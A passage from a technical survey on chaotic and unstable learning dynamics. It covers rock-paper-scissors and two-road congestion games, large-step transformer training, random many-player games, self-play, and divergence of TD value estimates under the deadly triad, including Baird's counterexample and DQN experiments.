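| Tie payoff | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon=0$ | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
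| $\epsilon=0.25$ | 0.0490 | 0.0353 | 0.0166 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 0.0616 | 0.0350 | 0.0281 | 0.0121 | 0.0002 |

The exponents in the first row should all be exactly zero, so their computed values also show the size of the numerical error. The smallest exponent that Sato and colleagues counted as chaotic, 0.0121, is more than eight times the largest of these errors.

With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $k=1$, a small difference doubles about every 11 units of time, roughly the time of one circuit near the equilibrium, so a difference of one part in a million reaches full size after about 220 units. Moving just one percentage point of probability from scissors to paper changes the chaotic start at $k=4$ into the regular start at $k=5$. Sato and colleagues concluded that one can't tell beforehand whether an arbitrary start will lead to regular or chaotic behaviour.

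This chaos is mild in some respects. Because the product of the six probabilities is constant, none of them can approach zero, so the policies can't collapse. When play starts at $k=1$, no action's probability falls below about 0.8%. Play that starts near the equilibrium also stays near it, and *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* plots one such path for rock-paper-scissors. Over time each player earns the equilibrium payoff on average, though with larger swings along the way.

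Sato and colleagues conjectured from this that sufficiently sophisticated rational players will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic, because opponents could exploit any other behavior. If a player's learning follows a regular path, anyone who can extrapolate the path can exploit it. They did not prove the conjecture. The extragradient method, which converges in matching pennies, is an example of the first outcome.

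### Ties that do not cancel, forgetting and mistakes

If $\epsilon_x+\epsilon_y$ is not zero, the product of probabilities is no longer constant. Sato and colleagues tried tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, so a tie was a small net loss for the pair. Both players moved towards the boundary, where they played almost pure rock, then paper, then scissors. Their stays near each action lengthened linearly. With payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, the same sequence appeared, but the length of each stay varied irregularly.

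Real learners also forget old rewards and sometimes choose actions by mistake. Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, added memory decay to the same kind of learner. With decay, the conservation law generally fails, and the system can have limit cycles (loops) and chaos, both of which attract nearby paths. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that mistakes can produce chaotic paths, but can also suppress chaos and lead the players to the equilibrium. Adding exploration therefore does not reliably prevent chaos.

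### Two roads and one map

The second kind of chaos arises in a game where the learners have no conflict. Each morning, $N$ drivers choose between two roads, and a fraction $x$ takes the first. The delays are $\alpha Nx$ on the first road and $\beta N(1-x)$ on the second. Everyone is better off if the traffic spreads out, and at equilibrium both roads have the same delay.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studied two drivers on two such roads. It proved that learning can end in a two-step cycle when the equilibrium is an even split, and that learning is chaotic in one game with an uneven split. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to a very large population and to every uneven split.

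The drivers learn by multiplicative weights with step size $h$, and a road's payoff is minus its delay, so the share on the first road changes as follows:

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{x_t\,e^{-h\alpha Nx_t}}{x_t\,e^{-h\alpha Nx_t}+(1-x_t)\,e^{-h\beta N(1-x_t)}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{-h\alpha Nx_t}$ leaves one exponential, with exponent $hN[\alpha x_t-\beta(1-x_t)]$. Collecting terms turns this into $a(x_t-b)$, where

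$$a=hN(\alpha+\beta),\qquad b=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

so the whole system is one map with two settings:

$$x\;\to\;\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

At equilibrium, a fraction $b$ of the traffic takes the first road. The parameter $a$ is the step size multiplied by the amount of traffic, so doubling the number of drivers has the same effect as doubling the step size.

The map is simpler in terms of the logit $\ell=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, because each morning subtracts $a(x-b)$ from it. A small deviation $\delta$ of $x$ from $b$ is a deviation of $\delta/[b(1-b)]$ in the logit. The update subtracts $a\delta$, and converting back gives

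$$\delta_{t+1}=[1-ab(1-b)]\,\delta_t$$

The equilibrium is stable while this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$a<\frac{2}{b(1-b)}$$

Above the limit, too many drivers leave the slower road at once. The other road becomes more crowded than the first was, and the drivers overreact again the next morning.

### From a steady split to chaos at $b=0.7$

In this example, $b=0.7$, so 70% of drivers should use the first road, and the limit is $2/0.21\approx9.52$. The table gives the long-run behaviour at several values of $a$, along with the ratio of the average total delay to its minimum. Chotibut and colleagues showed that this ratio is $1+\mathrm{Var}(x)/[b(1-b)]$.

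| $a$ | Share of drivers on the first road | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | settles at 0.700 | none |
| 10 | alternates between 0.827 and 0.573 | 8% |
| 13.5 | repeats 0.917, 0.371, 0.980, 0.532 | 31% |
| 16 | shows no repeating pattern | about 30% |
| 18 | can repeat 0.9996, 0.922, 0.179 | 65% |

A small error in the logit changes by a factor of $1-ax(1-x)$ at each step, and the product of these factors around a cycle shows whether the cycle is stable. The two-step cycle becomes unstable near $a=12.9$, where a four-step cycle replaces it. The four-step cycle becomes unstable near 13.9. Further doublings follow at shorter and shorter intervals of $a$, and this period doubling leads to chaos. At $a=16$, a run starting from $x=0.2$ goes through 0.999, 0.862, 0.318, 0.995, 0.651 and 0.803. The average logarithm of the error factor over the first 50 steps is about 0.3, so small errors grow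 by about a third per step on average.

The average share of drivers is 0.7 in every row of the table. The deviations from 0.7 sum to the total change in the logit divided by $-a$. As in matching pennies, this sum is bounded, so the average deviation shrinks to zero. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium, even at $a=18$, when they spend 65% more time than necessary.

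With an even split ($b=0.5$), the limit is 8. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any $a$ above this, almost every start leads to a two-step cycle. There is no chaos, but the outcome can be worse. As $a$ grows, nearly all the drivers crowd onto one road and then the other, and the average delay approaches twice the minimum.

### What Li–Yorke chaos guarantees

Chotibut and colleagues proved that, for any uneven split, the map has a three-step cycle once $a$ is large enough. At $b=0.7$ this cycle first appears near $a=17.9$. By two classical theorems, a continuous map of an interval with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense. In this kind of chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting points such that runs from any two of these points repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate by more than some fixed distance.

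The definition allows such starting points to be rare. At $a=18$ the map is Li–Yorke chaotic, but the three-step cycle in the table is also stable, because its error factors multiply to about 0.49. Any run that comes close enough to the cycle settles into it and becomes predictable. Chotibut and colleagues likewise describe stable cycles of various lengths that appear and disappear as traffic grows. So a proof of Li–Yorke chaos shows that irregular runs exist, but a positive Lyapunov exponent along a typical run is better evidence that an experimenter will see them.

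### Repeating a run and lowering the learning rate

Both systems are deterministic, so the same start and the same arithmetic give the same run. But two computers may add numbers in a different order and disagree in the sixteenth digit. With the exponents above, that disagreement takes about 120 mornings to reach full size in the road game at $a=16$, and about 600 units of time in rock-paper-scissors at $\epsilon=0.5$ and $k=1$. Higher precision helps only a little, because each extra digit delays this by a fixed amount, about eight mornings in the road game. Averages are much easier to reproduce than individual paths.

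Lowering the learning rate, the usual remedy for unstable training, works only in the road game. Cutting the step size by slightly more than 40% takes that game from $a=16$ to below 9.52, where the equilibrium is stable. The chaos in the road game comes from using multiplicative weights with large steps rather than from the game itself.

In rock-paper-scissors, learning stays chaotic with a smaller step size, and the learners just follow the chaotic path more closely. Halving the step size halves the growth of errors per step, but the learners need twice as many steps to cover the same distance. Finite steps can also add instability. Chotibut and colleagues cite a proof by Cheung and Piliouras that multiplicative weights with a constant step size is chaotic in zero-sum games too.

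If the number of drivers is fixed, gradually shrinking the step size eventually brings $a$ below the limit, but Chotibut and colleagues warn that the drivers may spend a very long time in chaos first. They also warn that $a$ may never fall below the limit if traffic grows as the steps shrink.

Chaos also hurts players more in the two-road game than in rock-paper-scissors. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* compares a related large-step model with the results of Sato and colleagues. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, paths return close to their starting points and the players lose nothing on average. Neither is true in the population game, even though the players' interests are closely aligned.

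### A linear transformer trained with large steps

The road game resembles ordinary training more than rock-paper-scissors does, because the drivers overshoot the minimum of one shared function. *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries* (Balasubramanian, 2026) analyses the same kind of overshoot in a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models. The paper first appeared in May 2026 as *Large-Step Training Dynamics of a Two-Factor Linear Transformer Model*. It covers supervised training, in which the correct answers are fixed in advance and there are no actions, rewards or opponents, so it is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

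The model has a single layer of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, without the usual softmax. Each prompt contains several pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule, then a new input whose output the model must predict. For one prompt and suitable starting parameters, every step of gradient descent is exactly a step of a map in two numbers:

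$$u\to u-(uv-\mu)v,\qquad v\to v-(uv-\mu)u$$

The product $uv$ is the rescaled prediction and $\mu$ is the rescaled target, so $uv-\mu$ is the error. The setting $\mu$ is proportional to the learning rate, the size of the correct answer and a measure of the loss function's curvature, so it has much the same role as $a$ in the two-road game.

If $u$ and $v$ start equal, they remain equal, and their common value $r$ follows

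$$r\to r(1+\mu-r^2)$$

The correct prediction is at $r=\sqrt\mu$. The slope there is $1-2\mu$, so the prediction is stable only for $\mu<1$. Above that, $r$ alternates between two values until $\mu=\sqrt5-1\approx1.24$, where it starts to cycle through four.

Farid (2026) studied the same cubic map in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, where it describes gradient descent on a loss with two equal valleys. When Farid's values are converted to $\mu$, an eight-step cycle occurs near 1.29, and all cycles of up to 64 steps end near 1.31. At $\mu=2$, if we substitute $r=2\cos\theta$, each step triples the angle $\theta$, apart from a change of sign, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln3$. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) also finds period doubling, windows of chaos and a solvable endpoint in a cubic map of gradient descent.

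As the learning rate rises, other simple supervised models follow the same route. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* reports it in a two-layer linear network trained on one example, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Matrix Factorization Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports it in deeper linear networks.

Balasubramanian's current version is mainly about noise. Training on a random batch of prompts gives the right gradient on average, but it can push the parameters out of a region that training on all the prompts would never leave. One simulation used $\mu=0.6$, well inside the stable range, with a mixture of 80% mild prompts and 20% that pulled the parameters much harder. Within 500 steps, nearly 100% of runs with one prompt per batch escaped and then diverged, compared with 96% of runs with two prompts and about 7% with four. For this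 mixture, Balasubramanian proved that training at any finite batch size eventually escapes from almost every starting point on the line $u=v$. These runs fail suddenly and unpredictably, as a chaotic run might, but at a learning rate where the map without noise is not chaotic.

The evidence from real networks is weaker. In four small language models with 1.4 million parameters, taking a single step with a smaller batch increased a measure of curvature more on average, as the theory predicts. Balasubramanian calls this a qualitative check.

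### Why a real transformer may stop short of chaos

Farid tested deterministic training on a one-block transformer, which learned to predict the next token in sequences from an artificial random process. Every step used all the data, so any irregularity had to come from the training rule itself. Farid tried 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 and repeated the sweep with three seeds.

In each sweep, training succeeded at 48 of the 56 learning rates, but no run settled at a fixed point. At the lowest learning rates, the loss rose and fell on alternate steps while slowly declining overall. The oscillation became larger and less regular as the learning rate rose. Near the upper limit, the boundary between success and divergence was irregular. With one seed, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47.

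Farid then measured how fast small differences grew in 26 of the successful runs. The largest growth factor in each run was between 0.9998 and 1.019 per two steps, which Farid describes as neutral or weakly chaotic. Even at 1.019, an error of one part in a million would take about 1,500 steps to reach full size, compared with about 46 in the road game at $a=16$. Farid did not claim to have found a full sequence of period doublings.

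The simple maps become chaotic because their settings stay fixed. In a network, however, the curvature tends to rise during training until the learning rate times the largest curvature reaches about 2, the usual limit for stability. The oscillation that begins there pushes the curvature back down. Farid found that this product stayed between 2.00 and 2.42 at every learning rate at which the network trained, so the network stayed near the first bifurcation instead of going through the whole sequence of bifurcations.

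A lower learning rate restores convergence in the two-road game, but in Farid's transformer it left the network at the edge of stability, with higher curvature and a smaller, more regular oscillation. That experiment used plain gradient descent on a tiny network, so the numbers may not apply to large models, which usually train with other optimisers and random batches.

### Chaos or noise in language-model reinforcement learning

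None of these experiments measures chaos in the reinforcement learning of a language model. Farid's table summarizing about 200 papers includes chaotic training but lists no reinforcement-learning run.

Different outcomes from repeated runs are not enough to show chaos. The Gemma run in the first section collapsed once but not when repeated with the same random seeds, so some small difference must have had a large effect. That difference could have grown exponentially, as it would under chaos, or it could have pushed the run across a stability boundary once, as in Balasubramanian's simulations, with no chaos before or after.

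A direct test for chaos would train two copies of a model from almost identical starting parameters, using exactly repeatable arithmetic. Both copies would receive the same prompts and random numbers, so sampling noise could not cause them to separate. If the distance between them grew exponentially, and at the same rate when the initial difference was ten times smaller, that would be good evidence of chaos.

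Language models complicate this test because they write in discrete tokens. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves every sampled token unchanged. Occasionally it changes one, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different and earn a different reward. The distance between the two copies would jump at that point instead of growing smoothly. Repeating the test with both copies learning from the same stored answers could separate the two effects, since any remaining growth would come from the updates alone. The stored answers would gradually become outdated, though, so this version would be useful only for a short stretch of training.

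## Random games with many actions and players: whether instability grows with size

The games so far gave each player two or three actions, whereas a language model chooses among a vast number of possible answers. Small games might overstate or understate the instability of large ones. Researchers can't work through large games one by one, so they fill payoff tables with random numbers, let simulated players learn, and count how often the learning settles.

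### Fifty actions and a fading memory

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players $N=50$ actions each. They drew each payoff from a normal distribution with mean zero and kept the payoff table fixed while the players learned. The correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs in the same cell sets how competitive the game is. At $\Gamma=-1$ one player's gain is the other's loss, at $\Gamma=0$ their payoffs are unrelated, and at $\Gamma=1$ they are identical.

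Each player has a softmax policy with logits $y_i=\beta Q_i$, where $Q_i$ is a running score for each action:

$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+u_i(t)$$

Here $u_i$ is the action's average payoff against the opponent's current policy. The intensity of choice, $\beta$, works like a learning rate, and the memory loss, $\alpha$, is the fraction of the old score that the player forgets at each step. With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights. For small $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the logits follow

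$$\dot y_i=u_i-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,y_i$$

if one unit of time is $1/\beta$ steps. Forgetting pulls every logit towards zero, and so pulls the policy towards uniform play. In matching pennies this changes the eigenvalues from $\pm i$ to $-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\pm i$. With $\alpha/\beta=0.05$, each turn around the equilibrium ends about 27% closer to it.

Learning can settle without solving the game. At a fixed point, each logit equals $\frac{\beta}{\alpha}u_i$, so players with strong memory loss settle near uniform play even if some actions have much higher payoffs than others.

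Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, describe how the outcome depends on the two settings:

| Payoffs | Strong memory loss | Weak memory loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** ($\Gamma>0$) | one fixed point | many fixed points; the start decides which |
| **Opposed** ($\Gamma<0$) | one fixed point | chaos |

Limit cycles are common near the boundaries, especially where $\Gamma$ is close to zero. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converge to a fixed point.

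The chaos can be much more extreme than in rock-paper-scissors with ties. In one of Galla and Farmer's runs, an action's probability fell as low as $10^{-72}$ between bursts of frequent use. The motion had the most dimensions at $\Gamma\approx-0.6$ with long memory, and they did not know why. They conjectured that some games are inherently unlearnable, because no player could collect enough data to forecast such motion. This conjecture goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one family of learning rules.

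### Adding players

Sanders and colleagues extended the model to $p$ players and calculated where the single stable fixed point disappears as $N$ becomes very large. The calculation is short when payoffs are uncorrelated. Multiply each probability by $N$, so that the average is 1, and let $q$ be the average square, which measures how uneven the policies are. With suitably scaled payoffs, an action's average payoff against the other players is a normal random number with variance $q^{p-1}$. At a fixed point, the logarithm of an action's probability therefore has variance $(\beta/\alpha)^2q^{p-1}$. A variable of this kind with mean 1 has a mean square equal to the exponential of that variance, so

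$$q=\exp\!\big[(\beta/\alpha)^2\,q^{\,p-1}\big]$$

Uneven policies make the payoffs more uneven, which makes the policies more uneven still. Writing $L=(p-1)\ln q$ turns the equation into $Le^{-L}=(p-1)(\beta/\alpha)^2$. The left side never exceeds $1/e$, so a solution exists only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\ \ge\ \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten, so games with more players need more memory loss before play settles. In zero-sum games with two players, any memory loss is enough for stability, but with three or more, chaos persists over a range of memory losses.

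The simulations behind this are small, because a game with ten players and ten actions per player has a hundred billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated two-player games with 50 actions per player, but five-player games with only four. With five players, the formula predicted a somewhat larger unstable region than the simulations showed.

The result also depends on how the intensity of choice scales with the size of the game. As the game grows, each action's payoff is averaged over more combinations of the opponents' actions, so the differences in payoff between actions shrink. Sanders and colleagues compensate by increasing the intensity of choice in proportion to $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$, since otherwise the players would hardly learn. Without that adjustment, the threshold for $\alpha/\beta$ becomes $\sqrt{e(p-1)/N^{p-1}}$. With 50 actions, this is 0.23 for two players and 0.047 for three,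 so adding a player at fixed settings makes learning more stable, but only because the players stay close to uniform play. Instability grows with the number of players if they keep responding strongly to what they learn.

Adding a third player can make learning chaotic even in a small game without random payoffs or rescaling. In *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020) studied three players who learn by the replicator equation, each playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors against both of the others. Two players with neutral ties follow regular paths. Three players also do when they start near the equilibrium, but simulations that started farther away were chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

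A game doesn't have to be large for chaos to occur, however. The two-road game has only two actions. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) proved that every two-action game in which players gain by choosing differently from each other has a learning rule that becomes chaotic when the time steps are large.

### Counting best-reply cycles

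A simpler kind of player always switches to the best reply to the opponent's last action. In matching pennies, two such players cycle through the four cells of the payoff table forever. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) counted how often random two-player games contain such loops.

When two players have two actions each, each player has one best reply to each of the opponent's actions, which gives $2^4=16$ possible arrangements. Two of them form a cycle, so one game in eight has a cycle when the players' payoffs are uncorrelated. With 30 actions, Pangallo and colleagues found at least one cycle in 84% of games. Cycles are more common in competitive games, where the players' payoffs are negatively correlated. With ten actions and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

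They then tested whether these loops predict when more realistic learners fail to converge. They scored each game by dividing the number of actions on loops by the number on loops or at pure equilibria, where each player's single action is a best reply to the other's. A game with one loop through two actions per player and one pure equilibrium scores 2/3. They generated 1,000 games with 20 actions and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The rules included a simple form of reinforcement learning, the replicator equation, Galla and Farmer's rule, and a version of that rule that anticipates the opponent's next policy. For every rule, the score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often learning failed to converge.

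That figure compares groups of games with the same set of cycles and pure equilibria, so it does not show that the score can predict what happens in a single game. Learners that failed to converge usually moved chaotically and did not closely follow the best-reply loops. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that the loops are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes convergence hard.

Pangallo and colleagues found less convergence in more competitive games, while Galla and Farmer found zero-sum games the easiest to stabilise. The results differ mainly because Pangallo and colleagues count any fixed point as success, and aligned payoffs produce many fixed points. Between uncorrelated and zero-sum payoffs, the effect of competition depends on forgetting. The players in Pangallo and colleagues' study forgot little: their $\alpha/\beta$ was 0.18 in the scaled units used above, about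 a ninth of the threshold for uncorrelated payoffs.

With more than two players, the order of play can matter more than the size of the game. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that if players take turns in a fixed rotation, the chance that best replies reach a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the game grows. About 63% of large games have a pure equilibrium, and when a random player moved each time, their simulations reached one in almost all of those games. A fixed rotation can trap the players in a loop that a random order eventually breaks.

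*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for best replies with inertia, in which players sometimes keep their old action. Among games with a pure equilibrium and very many actions, this rule eventually converges in all but about 1.3% of three-player games and 0.002% of four-player games. The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

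Heinrich and colleagues showed that in two-player games with $m$ actions per player, the chance of convergence is close to $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ for large $m$, in either order of play. That is 32% for 30 actions and 18% for 100. So for best-reply players, going from two actions to many makes learning less stable, but adding a third player can make it much more stable. In Sanders and colleagues' model, where all players adjust their strategies slightly at every step, extra players make learning less stable.

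### A small game inside two networks

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues studied whether the many shared parameters of a neural network would break up the cycling. They used hidden games, in which the outputs of two networks are the policies in a small zero-sum game.

Suppose the game has two actions per player. The first network has parameters $\theta$ and plays its first action with probability $f(\theta)$. The second has parameters $\phi$ and plays its first action with probability $g(\phi)$. The equilibrium is at $f=f^*$ and $g=g^*$. If the first player minimises the payoff and the second maximises it, then

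$$\dot\theta=-v\,(g-g^*)\,\nabla f(\theta),\qquad \dot\phi=v\,(f-f^*)\,\nabla g(\phi)$$

where $v$ is a constant from the payoff table. The opponent affects $\theta$ only through the number in front of $\nabla f$. That number can speed up, slow down or reverse the motion, but it can't move $\theta$ off the curve that plain gradient ascent on $f$ would follow from the same start. However many parameters the network has, it only moves back and forth along this curve. The outputs therefore obey two equations of their own:

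$$\dot f=-v\,\|\nabla f\|^2(g-g^*),\qquad \dot g=v\,\|\nabla g\|^2(f-f^*)$$

These conserve the sum

$$\int_{f^*}^{f}\frac{s-f^*}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\,ds+\int_{g^*}^{g}\frac{s-g^*}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,ds$$

where each gradient is taken at the point on the curve whose output is $s$. Both terms are zero at the equilibrium and grow with distance from it, so the outputs typically move around closed loops. Softmax players in matching pennies are the simplest case.

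The proof assumes continuous time, smooth networks, separate parameters for each player and a single equilibrium in which both players mix their actions. Training must also start from a point that Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call safe, meaning that neither output begins where its gradient is zero and each network can reach its equilibrium output along its own curve. From other starts, training can stop at a point that is not a solution of the game. With more actions, play can be recurrent instead of looping, as in their simulations of rock-paper-scissors. Finite gradient steps push play outwards, as they do in the original small game.

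Training a language model on even two prompts violates the main assumption. The model's parameters then move along a changing mixture of two gradients, $h_1\nabla f_1+h_2\nabla f_2$, and can leave the single curve. Cycling may still occur, but this argument no longer proves it. The proof also fails if one network plays both sides, because the players then share their parameters.

### Which language-model training has an opponent

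Training against a fixed verifier involves only one learner. If the model follows the gradient of expected reward $J$ continuously, then $\dot J=\|\nabla J\|^2$, so the reward never falls and the policy can't leave a state and later return to it. Large steps, sampling noise or a faulty reward can still destabilise such a run, but cycles caused by learners reacting to each other can't. The results on random games are mainly relevant to self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, and to training a model together with its judge. Johnston and colleagues give debate between AI models as an example of a game with many actions.

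If the random games are a guide, the payoffs and the KL penalty matter more in these settings than the number of possible answers. For a learner that uses multiplicative weights, a KL penalty acts like memory loss, except that it pulls the policy towards the reference model instead of towards uniform play. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ corresponds to the penalty's strength. A debate in which one side's win is the other's loss is a two-player zero-sum game, so even a weak penalty should eventually damp the cycling if the steps are small enough. A judge rewarded for accuracy has interests partly opposed to those of a model rewarded for pleasing it. Such games lie between zero-sum and uncorrelated, where a weak penalty may not be enough.

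There are good reasons to doubt the numbers, though. In a random table, neighbouring actions have unrelated payoffs. Two paraphrases of an answer usually earn the same reward, so a language model has far fewer distinct choices than possible texts. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with Robert May's work in ecology, which showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ones have still lasted a long time, and ecologists are still working out what makes them different.

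The simulated players also score every action at every step, including actions they almost never choose, but a language model learns only from the answers it samples. An answer whose probability had fallen to $10^{-72}$ would never be sampled again, so motion that is chaotic in the simulation could end in collapse in a real run.

The training score is a poor way to detect cycling in self-play, because a model playing an equal copy of itself wins about half the time whether it is improving or cycling. Matches between saved versions are more informative. If version 300 beats version 200 and version 200 beats version 100, but version 100 beats version 300, then later versions are not simply stronger. Each pair would need about 1,000 games to reduce the standard error of the win rate to 1.6 percentage points. To show that the policy also returns toward its earlier behavior, one would measure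 its KL divergence from an early version on a fixed set of prompts and check whether the divergence repeatedly falls after rising.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues have applied related tools to smaller systems, using Lyapunov exponents and recurrence plots, which mark the times when a system returns close to an earlier state. They tested tabular and neural-network learners on four repeated matrix games and one larger environment, and report that the measures corresponded closely to how training behaved. Such environments are a useful intermediate test because they include sampling noise and shared parameters but need little enough compute to run many times.

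## A two-state problem in which value estimates explode, and its test in deep networks

A learner that follows the gradient of expected reward in small enough steps does not lose reward on average. But many reinforcement-learning programs also learn to predict future reward, and the usual rule for learning those predictions does not follow the gradient of any function. The predictions can grow without limit even with one learner, no opponent and no noise.

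A state is a situation the learner can be in, such as a position in a game. Its value is the average total reward that a policy collects from there onward, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The most direct way to learn a value is to play to the end, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. This is slow in long tasks, and the totals can vary a lot between attempts.

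Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end. After one step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner adds the reward $R$ to its discounted estimate for $s'$ and moves its estimate for $s$ towards the sum:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,[R+\gamma v(s')-v(s)]\,\nabla v(s)$$

Here $w$ stands for the adjustable weights, $v$ for the estimated value and $\alpha$ for the step size. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. The rule treats the target $R+\gamma v(s')$ as a fixed number, although the target changes with the weights.

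### Two states that share one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in the 1990s how value estimates can explode with a single weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) used their example as the starting point for a large experiment. In the example, the first of two states always leads to the second, and every reward is zero. The learner values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. Both true values are zero, so $w=0$ is exactly right.

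Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The target is $2\gamma w$, the estimate is $w$ and the gradient is 1, so

$$w\;\to\;w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w)=[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)]\,w$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each step multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and after 100 steps the error is about 2,200 times as large. Whenever the estimate rises, its target rises 1.8 times as far, so the gap between them widens. A smaller step size only delays the explosion. With $\alpha=0.01$, the error is about 2,900 times as large after 1,000 steps. The error shrinks only if the discount is below one half.

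The estimates explode when the learner updates the second state too rarely. Suppose that state leads back to itself nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode. At $\gamma=0.9$, its target is $0.9\times0.9\times2w=1.62w$, which is below its estimate of $2w$. The gradient there is 2, so an update changes $w$ by $-0.76\alpha w$, while an update in the first state changes it by $+0.8\alpha w$. A learner that updates each state as it visits it spends an average of ten steps in the second state for each visit to the first, so $w$ falls to zero. Updating both states equally often does not always prevent the explosion. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first state's update raises $w$by $0.98\alpha w$ and the second's lowers it by only $0.44\alpha w$, so $w$ still explodes.

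### Baird's counterexample

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave a larger example, which in its usual form has seven states and eight weights. Every reward is again zero. The first six states have values $2w_1+w_8$ to $2w_6+w_8$, and the seventh has $w_7+2w_8$. The learner estimates the value of a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its data come from a different policy that visits all seven equally often. Six in seven updates therefore move $w_8$ towards a target in which it is doubled. Updates in the seventh state would correct this, but they are too rare.

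The weights diverge even though the learner has more weights than states and could represent the right answer in many ways. They also diverge when the learner updates all states at once using exact averages, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

### The deadly triad and its cures

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning calls the combination behind both examples the deadly triad. Its ingredients are function approximation (states share weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, which come from a different policy from the one being valued. Each ingredient has a direct cure:

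| Ingredient | Cure | Effect when $w$ would otherwise explode |
|---|---|---|
| **Function approximation** | Store a separate number for each state | The first value settles at $\gamma$ times the second, which stays put |
| **Bootstrapping** | Train on complete returns | The target is the true total, zero, so $w$ shrinks |
| **Off-policy data** | Update states as often as the policy visits them | Updates in the second state outweigh those in the first |

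Proofs support the first and last rows. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) reports that Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning, a method for learning the values of actions, converges when it stores values in a table. It also reports that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning with linear estimates converges when the data is on-policy.

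A multi-step return also weakens bootstrapping without removing it, because it adds up several real rewards before it bootstraps. If the learner looks four steps ahead in the two-state problem with the nine-in-ten loop, the target for the first state falls from $1.8w$ to $0.96w$, so $w$ shrinks.

The most common remedy in deep networks is a target network, an old copy of the network that supplies the targets and is refreshed at intervals. It leaves all three conditions in place. If the learner copies $w$ every 100 steps in the two-state example, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.8 between copies instead of 2,200. It still diverges, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, but more slowly. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved convergence for several off-policy methods with linear estimates, but they also needed a penalty on large weights and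 a rule that keeps the weights within bounds.

Other methods change the update. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important solutions for valuing a fixed policy. Gradient TD follows the gradient of a real objective, and emphatic TD reweights the updates to correct for the mismatched data. Neither has replaced target networks in practice. Gradient TD stops the divergence on Baird's example but converges very slowly there. Yao (2023) set out to explain this slow convergence in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*.

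### The test on 57 Atari games

These examples suggest that the value estimates of the deep Q-network, or DQN, were at risk of exploding, because it combines all three ingredients. It estimates the value of each action with a neural network, bootstraps after one step, and learns from a replay buffer, a store of moves that its older policies made. Yet DQN learned to play many Atari video games from screen images.

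Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore varied each ingredient. Their agents bootstrapped after one, three or ten steps and used networks of four sizes. To make the data more off-policy, the agents replayed moves with large prediction errors more often, at four levels of emphasis. These choices, together with four versions of the update rule and an optional correction for the uneven replay, gave 336 settings. They ran each setting three times on each of 57 games, for a total of about 57,000 runs.

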